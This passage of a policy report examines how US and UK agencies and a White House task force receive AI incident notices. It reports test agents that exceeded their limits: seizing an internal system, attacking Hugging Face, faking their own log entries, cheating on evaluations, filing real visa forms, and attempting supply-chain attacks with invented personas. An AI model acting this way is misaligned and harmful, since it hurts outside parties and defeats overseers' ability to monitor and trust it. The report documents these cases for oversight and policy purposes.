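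On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who would not be named. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and instead sent a statement about the Super Intelligence Force, its new AI task force.

Critics told the Associated Press that they feared political decisions on matters as serious as bioweapons. The centre's findings could be changed or played down to suit an industry that the administration has largely trusted to police itself. An informal arrangement also makes it harder for outsiders to see who asked for a change. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, said the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such policy.

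Others see an opportunity, because staff with direct access to the White House might get more attention for their findings, and perhaps more money. Events in spring 2026 offer some evidence for this view. The centre tested Anthropic's newest models, but its results seem to have had little influence on the government's decisions about them.

Both sides describe real weaknesses, but distance from the White House was not protecting the centre much. The White House removed Burns, and the administration halted publication, while the centre's staff still reported through the Commerce Department. Closer access could at least get an urgent notice to someone with authority, but it could also lead a company on bad terms with the administration to say less. A notice from Anthropic, for example, would go to an office that answers informally to the White House, which removed Burns partly because he had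 worked at Anthropic.

The arrangement also depends on individuals. Cairncross left his post in November, and Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, succeeded him, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. So one of the two White House officials who were supposed to oversee the centre's staff had left within about six weeks of the reported plan.

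### Bills to write the centre into law

No statute establishes the centre, so an administration can rename it, change its mandate or close it. Obernolte's bill would establish it in law. The House Science Committee advanced the bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Under the 16 June text of the committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the centre would stay inside NIST and be renamed again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The section that creates it would expire after five years.

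The bill would mostly write into law what the centre already does. Agreements with developers would remain voluntary, and the director could choose whether to publish an evaluation. The centre would gain no power to write or enforce rules. But the director would get a seat in any interagency White House process on AI policy, and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. This would put some of the access that the centre's staff now get informally on a legal basis that Congress could check.

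The confidentiality clause would bar the centre from publishing information from a developer without that developer's consent. It would also bar federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate the developer's related activities. A developer could therefore report a dangerous capability without fear that its report would lead to a penalty, but a state regulator who received the same information through the centre would need another basis for acting on it.

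An earlier draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, would have changed the centre much more. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, would have made the centre a designated recipient with a legal duty to read what it received. Developers would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the centre. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have had 24 hours to tell law enforcement. The largest developers would also have had a confidential way to report catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, much as they do in California.

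Under the draft, the director would have had to review every developer's report and limit access to staff who needed it. State attorneys general could have opted in to receive the reports too. A developer that broke the rules would have faced a fine of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. The centre would also have licensed outside auditors and referred problems the auditors found to the Attorney General.

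The two proposals differ just as much on money. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years. Obernolte has said the centre probably needs close to that, according to FedScoop's coverage page, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. His committee's bill authorises only $20 million a year, because a House rule ties the amount to a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Transformer reports that the rule stopped some members from introducing amendments to raise the figure.

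| Amount a year | What it would pay for, or where it comes from |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The appropriation for fiscal year 2026 |
| about $15 million | The same appropriation plus half of the two-year loan |
| $20 million | The AI Security and Innovation Act |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a limited centre that runs basic evaluations |
| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal year 2027 |
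| $84 million | IFP's estimate for all of the centre's tasks under the AI Action Plan |
| $100 million | The Obernolte and Trahan draft |

IFP estimates that with $26 million, its lower figure, the centre could test new models for the main risks but would lack the capacity to work AI incident response into industry standards. IFP prepared its figures for the Action Plan's tasks, which don't include a legal duty to receive and review incident reports from every frontier developer. The $100 million in the draft would have covered that duty and the licensing of auditors.

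None of this is law yet. Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. The incident-reporting rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. It would set national standards for incident reports, audits and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

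Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act with broader incident reporting and may go ahead without Obernolte.

### How the centre would handle a notice

If OpenAI had called the centre on 5 July, when it discovered that its agents had taken control of an internal system, it would probably have known who to contact, because it had worked with the centre's testers for almost two years. A developer without an agreement with the centre would have had more trouble. The only contact heading on the centre's web page is for media inquiries, and the page lists no address for risk notices.

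The call would also have come on the Sunday of the Independence Day weekend. The centre's published mandate doesn't require it to have someone on duty or to rank notices by urgency. It has a few dozen staff at most, so round-the-clock cover would be expensive. The centre could ask a larger agency to take calls out of hours, but whoever answered would need to know when to wake one of the centre's specialists.

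The centre's main strength is that its specialists would have been well placed to understand the notice once they had it. They had run dozens of evaluations on models with reduced safeguards, so they wouldn't have mistaken an unfiltered test model for a product on sale. Their research blog has a post on how agents cheat on evaluations, the behaviour that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Checking the company's account would have been harder. If OpenAI had agreed, the centre could have tested the research model, which the outside investigators were never able to run, but it could not have insisted on seeing the agents' logs. An investigation as large as the one Wijk and colleagues carried out in August would also have strained its budget, since the $400,000 in computing credits alone equals 4% of the centre's $10 million appropriation. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluations, told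 the Associated Press that the federal government has no standard way to test how safely agents behave. He pointed out that checking an agent's final result can miss a serious mistake made along the way.

The centre could have reached specialists in other agencies quickly through the TRAINS Taskforce, and its mandate includes coordinating with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. But those agencies may not have what they need. IFP notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend critical infrastructure, still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release. Published descriptions of the centre's work don't explain how it would warn a private company such as Hugging Face. If OpenAI had refused to stop the test, the centre would have had to find an official with the power to force the company to stop.

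The centre has completed at least 40 evaluations, some of them on models that perhaps no other government office has seen, and these are a good starting point for the record it would keep. A later official could check a new notice against the results if the files stay together and someone remembers what is in them. That is harder to count on now that two directors have left in four months and three senior officials are due to move to the White House.

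## The White House task force and the US security agencies

Frontier developers now have several federal offices to notify besides CAISSI. In June 2026 President Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) roles in reviewing new models and fixing the software flaws the models find. In October he named the leaders of a White House task force on AI, and within a week they told developers that reporting incidents was "not optional". Officials close to the president have also decided what happens to individual models, with little input from CAISSI's technical staff.

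### The executive order of June 2026

By early May the West Wing and the National Security Council were working towards an agreement with the leading developers, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The companies cooperated partly to avoid harsher measures. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that Trump abruptly postponed an executive order in late May and signed a nearly identical one on 2 June.

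The order is mostly about cybersecurity. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives each agency a different job:

- The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates searches for software flaws, confirms that a flaw is real and decides which patches should go out first.
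- The NSA had 60 days, working with the Treasury and CISA, to build classified tests of how well AI models can attack software. Its director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
- CISA had 30 days to issue binding security directives to civilian federal agencies. It also had to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

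The Treasury, the NSA and CISA also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the order, a developer can ask officials whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. A developer could use this route to share a finding like OpenAI's that Astra had reached its Critical level. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licences or compulsory approval before release.

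The route is narrow because the threshold depends only on cyber capability. A model would not be covered for being able to help someone make a pathogen. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that major developers might decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order brought no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically asked for any for the clearinghouse in fiscal year 2027. The paper also noted that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give attackers a target.

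A developer may not learn much in return. The order directs officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and Senator Budd's office read this as letting the NSA's director decide when sharing is appropriate.

The framework was due on 1 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that White House officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others that week but didn't publish it. Representative Trahan said AI governance belonged in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". According to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*, people on both sides of the debate over regulation criticised the framework.

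The NSA has good reason to keep its tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and an attacker could learn what the government worries about. The reason for keeping the procedure for requesting a review secret is less clear. A smaller company that wasn't part of the discussions can't look up how to send the government a notice under the framework.

In a separate national security memorandum, Trump told the agencies to set up another channel by October, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. It would be a partnership programme with frontier developers for sharing threat intelligence and running joint test attacks on models.

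### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump named four officials to lead the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. All four kept their existing jobs. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority. It therefore has to work through the powers of the agencies its members run.

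Geller (2026) wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the new arrangement. Its absence is odd because the group is concerned with AI agents breaking into computer systems, and CISA's main job is defending civilian networks.

### Twenty visa applications

The task force received its first case within a week. Anthropic had told a model it was testing to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed one application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. A State Department official said the department had processed none of them and that the model had not compromised its systems.

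Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the State Department on Thursday 8 October. The next day it contacted the Super Intelligence Force about this and other incidents, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The force's leaders replied the same day with a public statement, which *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed in full.

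The leaders told Anthropic to be open with the affected organisations and the public, and to help anyone it had harmed. They said all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair any harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement and put safeguards in place. They called this "a critical national security obligation" and said they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

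The statement doesn't define an incident, give an address for reports, or make clear whether "immediately" means after an event or after its discovery. Anthropic could not have reported the May application in May, because nobody at the company knew about it for another four months. If the deadline runs from discovery, a company that monitors its agents poorly has less to report and is never late, but if it runs from the event, almost any company could be in breach without knowing it.

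### What stands behind the demand

In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. But the demand came in a statement by four officials, not in a regulation. A federal agency can impose a general duty on private companies only if Congress has given it the power to do so, and it usually has to propose a rule and take public comments first. The October statement cites no law, whereas the Biden-era reporting rule rested on the Defense Production Act.

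The leaders referred to a "memorandum of understanding" with frontier developers, presumably the accord that Trump and several AI chief executives signed at the White House in September. The accord isn't legally binding either, though Trump has called it "morally binding". Members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the task force's first formal meeting on 15 October, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

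Curi and colleagues noted that the statement didn't explain what would happen to a company that failed to report. Clayton has since said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reports that Kupor also named the Securities and Exchange Commission and said the task force would rely on existing criminal and civil law. It adds that legal experts doubt product liability and anti-hacking laws fit AI models well. Hacking laws, for example, generally punish people who break in on purpose, and Anthropic didn't intend its model to file visa applications. Existing laws could still apply to a company that lies to investigators or misleads its customers, but none of them makes it an offence not to report to the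 task force.

The other sanction, export controls, is quicker. Michael vowed to use them and other executive tools against developers that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The administration had already used export controls against Anthropic in June, with severe effect. The demand has no clear legal force, but a large developer would take a real commercial risk by ignoring it.

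The task force took a softer tone at its 12 November meeting, where officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, to encourage reporting. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* reports this in Arabic, relaying Bloomberg, which cited an unnamed administration official. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes a narrower discussion about operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. Either way, the officials' recommendation to agencies wouldn't stop a private lawsuit, so a developer's lawyers are unlikely to rely on it.

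### The reporting process that Emil Michael is designing

At the October meeting the force divided its work among three committees. Kupor leads the one on critical infrastructure, Ferguson the one on law enforcement, and Michael the one on reporting and response. According to the White House, Michael's job includes developing ways for developers to give "early warnings and systemized notifications" of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". (A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.)

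On 12 November Michael told the group about "progress" on national standards for reporting safety incidents, and about his work with AI companies on the procedure. The administration had still not announced any mandatory reporting requirement, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, published after that meeting. The task force has until 12 February 2027, 120 days from 15 October. A developer with something to report in December 2026 should therefore probably assume the process will be unfinished and report to the recipients that the security agencies named in October.

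### The October guidance on control incidents

On 16 October, a week after the task force called reporting compulsory, three agencies published ten practices for handling incidents, which they called voluntary. CAISSI developed them with CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, which is probably the new name of its AI Security Center. The practices are meant for organisations that train and test highly capable AI agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, and draw on NIST's existing advice for ordinary cybersecurity incidents, according to The Vanguard USA and ExecutiveGov.

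The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. The limits can define the task or keep humans in charge, and they can be implicit. In the visa case, Anthropic's staff may never have written down that the model must not submit the form to the real State Department, but the practice copy made that limit obvious. An event can be a control incident even if it harms nobody outside the company.

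A control near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

These definitions separate two kinds of event that often look alike in the news. In a cybersecurity incident, somebody attacks a computer system or its data. In a control incident, the AI agent is the source of the trouble. The same event can be both, as the attack on Hugging Face was. Michael's list starts from breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, so it covers different ground from the guidance:

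| Event | Michael's process, as the White House describes it | October guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A user tricks a model into helping with an attack | Covered, as a jailbreak | Not a control incident, because an attacker directed it |
| Thieves copy a model's weights | Covered, as a breach | A cybersecurity incident, which the company may have to report to CISA |
| A test agent files real visa applications | Covered only if it counts as one of the "other issues" | Probably a control incident |
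| An agent finds a way out of its test environment, and staff stop the run before it leaves | Unclear | A near-miss |

The guidance would have helped OpenAI's staff in the summer. Under the October definitions, the agent activity they let continue on 27 June was at least a near-miss and most likely a control incident, and the takeover of an internal system on 5 July was clearly a control incident. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the actions were "significant", which its responders had already misjudged once.

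The agencies ask developers to meet any existing legal duties, including duties to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. They also ask developers to voluntarily send information about control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA's center, and to tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

They also ask developers to keep the evidence a good report needs, including model weights, test environments and logs that are hard to tamper with. Developers should reconstruct what the agents did, look for the root cause, and check that monitoring and shutdown controls work before restarting the agents. Tamper-resistant logs would have helped the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who found that agents had faked entries in their own records.

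Near-miss reports are useful because they show which controls keep nearly failing, but Hoefer points out that they also create legal risk. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. A company will hesitate to write this down for the government if it doesn't have to. The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies that voluntarily share information about cyber threats, was due to lapse in early December unless Congress extended it again. Even if it is extended, it may not cover a report about an agent's odd behaviour, because it was written with attacks on computers in mind.

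### Who decided on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models with advanced cyber skills. This was the administration's strongest action against a developer in 2026. Anthropic effectively had to switch off both models for all customers worldwide to be sure of complying. The action reportedly began with information from Amazon, which told officials how a user could get around the safeguards, according to Coleman (2026), in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*.

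The bureau formally made the decision, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle among people who had influence with the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Lutnick seems to have had less influence, although CAISI and the bureau are both part of his department.

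CAISI's staff took part. The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Chris Fall, then its director, reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. He also held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But Fall wasn't among the seven officials Politico listed as weighing in on the White House's first response to Mythos, and his meetings came the following Monday.

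Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. By the end of June, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with officials on protocols and strengthen Fable 5's filters against dangerous cyber uses. These are sensible technical conditions, and CAISSI's tests may have helped to shape them. Transformer relies partly on unnamed sources and argues for a stronger centre, so its account may understate the staff's role. Even so, it would be hard to argue that the staff's findings drove the decision.

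Much less is public about GPT-5.6. Transformer reports that the administration delayed OpenAI's model and then approved it, with CAISI only "peripherally involved". It doesn't name the officials who decided. The approval is hard to reconcile with the June order, which doesn't authorise mandatory approval before release. OpenAI may have waited because it had seen, or could guess, what the government might do to a company that didn't.

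A release decision also gives little information about how a company uses a model in-house. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing it.

The Mythos case gives developers a reason not to report jailbreaks of their own models to the government. Fixing a reported jailbreak can take a company days or weeks, but this one led officials to order a measure that took two products off the market. The limits on liability that officials discussed in November concern cybersecurity incidents, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that they would restrict export controls.

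### From the first call to the file

If another developer discovers that a test agent has been sending forms to a federal website, or doing something worse, the company could notify the Super Intelligence Force, CAISSI, the NSA's center, CISA, the agency that runs the website and, if the agent used an unknown software flaw, the Treasury's clearinghouse. The public accounts don't show which office takes the lead or whether the offices pass notices to one another. Anthropic contacted the State Department and the force separately, a day apart.

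The task force has no visible way to sort notices by urgency. Its leaders ask for everything "immediately", so a notice about 20 unprocessed visa forms gets the same treatment as one about an attack in progress. The NSA and CISA have long handled urgent security alerts and would probably do better, but under the guidance they receive different kinds of report.

The task force has to borrow technical expertise from the NSA, which can judge a claim that a model is dangerously good at hacking, and from CAISSI, whose specialists can make sense of an agent that cheats on its tests. Kupor has said the task force focuses less on assessing what frontier models can do and more on standards based on existing law. That could lead officials to ask which law an incident broke before they ask whether other models are likely to do the same thing.

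Kupor has also promised that the government will verify companies' claims. "We're not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to say they have done their work, he told CNBC, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check. For now, giving access to models under the June order and sharing logs under the October guidance are both voluntary. The FTC and the Justice Department can compel a company to produce documents in an investigation, which CAISI can't. But Ferguson, the head of the FTC, sits on the task force that wants early, candid warnings from developers, and companies that expect him to see their notices will have lawyers write them.

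The arrangement works best when a notice needs to reach somebody powerful. Clayton, Michael and Ferguson can each call on a large agency, and the June export controls showed that the administration can take a model away from customers within days. The arrangement is less suited to warning outside victims of a threat. In October the task force left Anthropic to inform the affected organisations. A company in Hugging Face's position would need a warning from an office that deals with private companies every day, and CISA, the obvious candidate, has no seat on the task force.

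Someone also has to keep the records, and the task force will last only 120 days unless the White House extends it. During that time it plans a study of AI risks led by Sacks, one of the people who fought over the Mythos decision. CAISSI and the NSA's center are better places for a lasting record, particularly of near-misses, but they will have only what developers choose to send them. The details that Anthropic gave the task force on 9 October may well be the first entry, if the task force passes them on before it closes.

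## The UK AI Security Institute

A frontier developer that wants to warn the British government about a model would most likely contact the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute has more than 100 technical staff, who test the strongest models and often see them before release. But no law requires a developer to tell it anything, hand over a model or answer its questions.

### Staff, money and place in government

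The government set up the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The *Performance report* of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) says the new name reflected a focus on national security risks. DSIT housed the institute at the time but no longer exists, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, places him at the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The institute has probably moved with him, so a developer whose contact details date from before the summer should check them.

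The institute does research and advises ministers, but it doesn't regulate anyone. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records a July 2025 parliamentary question about whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, the minister who answered, said existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

In its annual report of July 2026, DSIT (2026) said the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. The department also set aside £240 million for it within a four-year research settlement. Spread evenly, that is £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million a year the institute gives on its website. On either figure it is well funded for this field, with several times CAISI's budget.

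The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing through the UK's AI Research Resource and supercomputing programme, though it shares those machines with other researchers. This access could still help in an investigation. Wijk and colleagues depended on OpenAI for the computing credits and the model they used to read the Hugging Face transcripts, whereas the institute could run an openly available model on British machines without relying on the company.

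The founders designed the institute "like a startup in the government". It recruits from AI companies, universities and the intelligence services. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, the interim director until Henry de Zoete took over, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The institute's description of itself does not list salaries, and they are hard to estimate from the budget, which also covers policy staff and operations.

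### What developers provide, and what they have promised

Voluntary agreements with the major developers let the institute test models before release and have the developers' misuse filters switched off, as CAISSI can. The institute also says it has "privileged access" to how companies develop their models. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations given access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release.

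Companies get free, expert testing in return. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release, DSIT reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. The institute had worked with companies to strengthen those protections. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried.

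None of the leading developers' published frameworks names the institute as an office to notify of a dangerous capability. Google's clause about "appropriate government authorities" comes closest, but Google could satisfy it by notifying only the US government. The clause Anthropic dropped had specified a US body. An access agreement might contain a firmer commitment to notify the institute, but the UK government describes these agreements as covering testing and research.

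Companies probably give much of the real warning in conversation. De Zoete has told MPs that the institute is in "daily conversation" with its industry partners, including Anthropic. This may well work better than a form, as long as the company wants to talk.

### When a developer declines

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time the company had done so. De Zoete told Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. The institute also tests some models after release, but this helped little with Mythos 5.1, which only approved partners could use.

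Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, in a story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior US official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". However, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, so a US review does not necessarily prevent British testing before release, though the time available depends on how early the US review finishes.

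Neither company faced consequences as a result, because the institute has no penalty to impose and nobody had broken a rule. The institute regained access through diplomacy. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request. The next day Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He cautioned in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

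### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The institute's most useful product for judging a notice about hacking is a set of tests it can run on any model it is given. They include 95 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, at four levels of difficulty. They also include cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI agent has to attack through many steps without help. The best known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete.

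Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step cyber test, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, in 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the hardest narrow tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6%, and GPT-5.4 52.4%. The institute updated its results in May, and Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that Mythos finished the 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts.

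With ten attempts per model, chance alone could turn three successes into six, and one extra success is not enough to rank Mythos Preview above GPT-5.5. The safer conclusion is that models had begun to finish an attack that none had finished before. An official who received a notice that a new model "can compromise a corporate network" could test it on the same 32 steps to find out whether that ability is new.

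The week after Anthropic announced Mythos, the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* told companies that the institute had found the model substantially more capable at attacking systems than anything it had assessed before. The letter also gave the institute's estimate that these capabilities were doubling every four months. The previous December, the institute had estimated a doubling time of about eight months for some cyber tasks.

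### The July test that reached real people

In late July 2026 the institute itself caused an incident. Its staff were comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. They had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions outside the test, aimed at real people and organisations.

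| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because somebody was alert.

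The table makes Mythos 5 look much worse than the others, and it probably did behave worse, but the nine runs aren't independent. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and it left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and reused. The institute can't yet say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

The institute was responsible for some of the causes. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task couldn't be solved within the rules, much like the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. Other agents misbehaved even though their tasks were solvable. OpenAI notes in its own account that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several that were off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet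 access with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

The agents' activity began on Saturday 25 July, and the institute noticed it the following Tuesday morning, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes of the alert, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. OpenAI's responders had let their test continue after their first alert in June.

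The institute then had to respond as it might expect a developer to. Before publishing anything, it told GitHub, the code-hosting platform where most of this had happened. The two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. The institute also contacted other affected parties and began reviewing the events with Anthropic and OpenAI. It had published a post and a technical report by 5 August, when Willison (2026), an independent software developer, wrote that it had "accidentally attacked other companies". The institute's post doesn't give the date it told GitHub or mention a report to the police.

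If a company had caused these events, the institute would have been the natural office to question it. The institute could hardly question itself, so it said it would work with METR on an independent review, whose scope they had not yet settled. The episode is also a warning to every government that tests models with their filters off, because its testing office may eventually have to issue a risk notice as well as receive them.

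### Testing Astra before release

The institute's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra covered the behaviour that had surprised its staff in July, this time with simulated open-source maintainers. Staff used a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and their targets were outside the scope of the task.

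Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a separate simulation that produced the opposite order, with 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra may misbehave less often in general but go further when a hacking task gives it the opportunity. An official who had seen only one of these results would have wrongly predicted the other, which is a good argument for letting a government office choose its own tests.

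OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. The institute's result became public on 28 September, though the company presumably knew it earlier. The institute could not have delayed the release, and customers deciding in those first weeks whether to give Astra access to their code didn't have the result.

### Who hears about the findings

The institute's findings reach the top of government fairly easily. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked the institute to publish a letter it had sent him about growing risks, including AI that could improve itself with little human involvement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He also wants developers to be "quick to report incidents", but for now this is one of the principles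 he hopes other countries will agree to, and no British law requires it.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps organisations deal with cyberattacks, is the most important contact during an incident. On 12 October, Narayan announced that the NCSC, the institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would "develop robust ways" to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The announcement came three months after the attack on Hugging Face and eleven weeks after the institute's own incident, which suggests that officials had been improvising until then.

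The link to the police is less clear. The police would need to know about an attack on a British company, but if the institute told a company that an agent had broken into its systems, the company would probably have to report the crime itself.

Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that its July request for a meeting with the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Foreign governments hear from the institute through bilateral contacts and an international network of testing bodies that it coordinates.

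### The bills before Parliament

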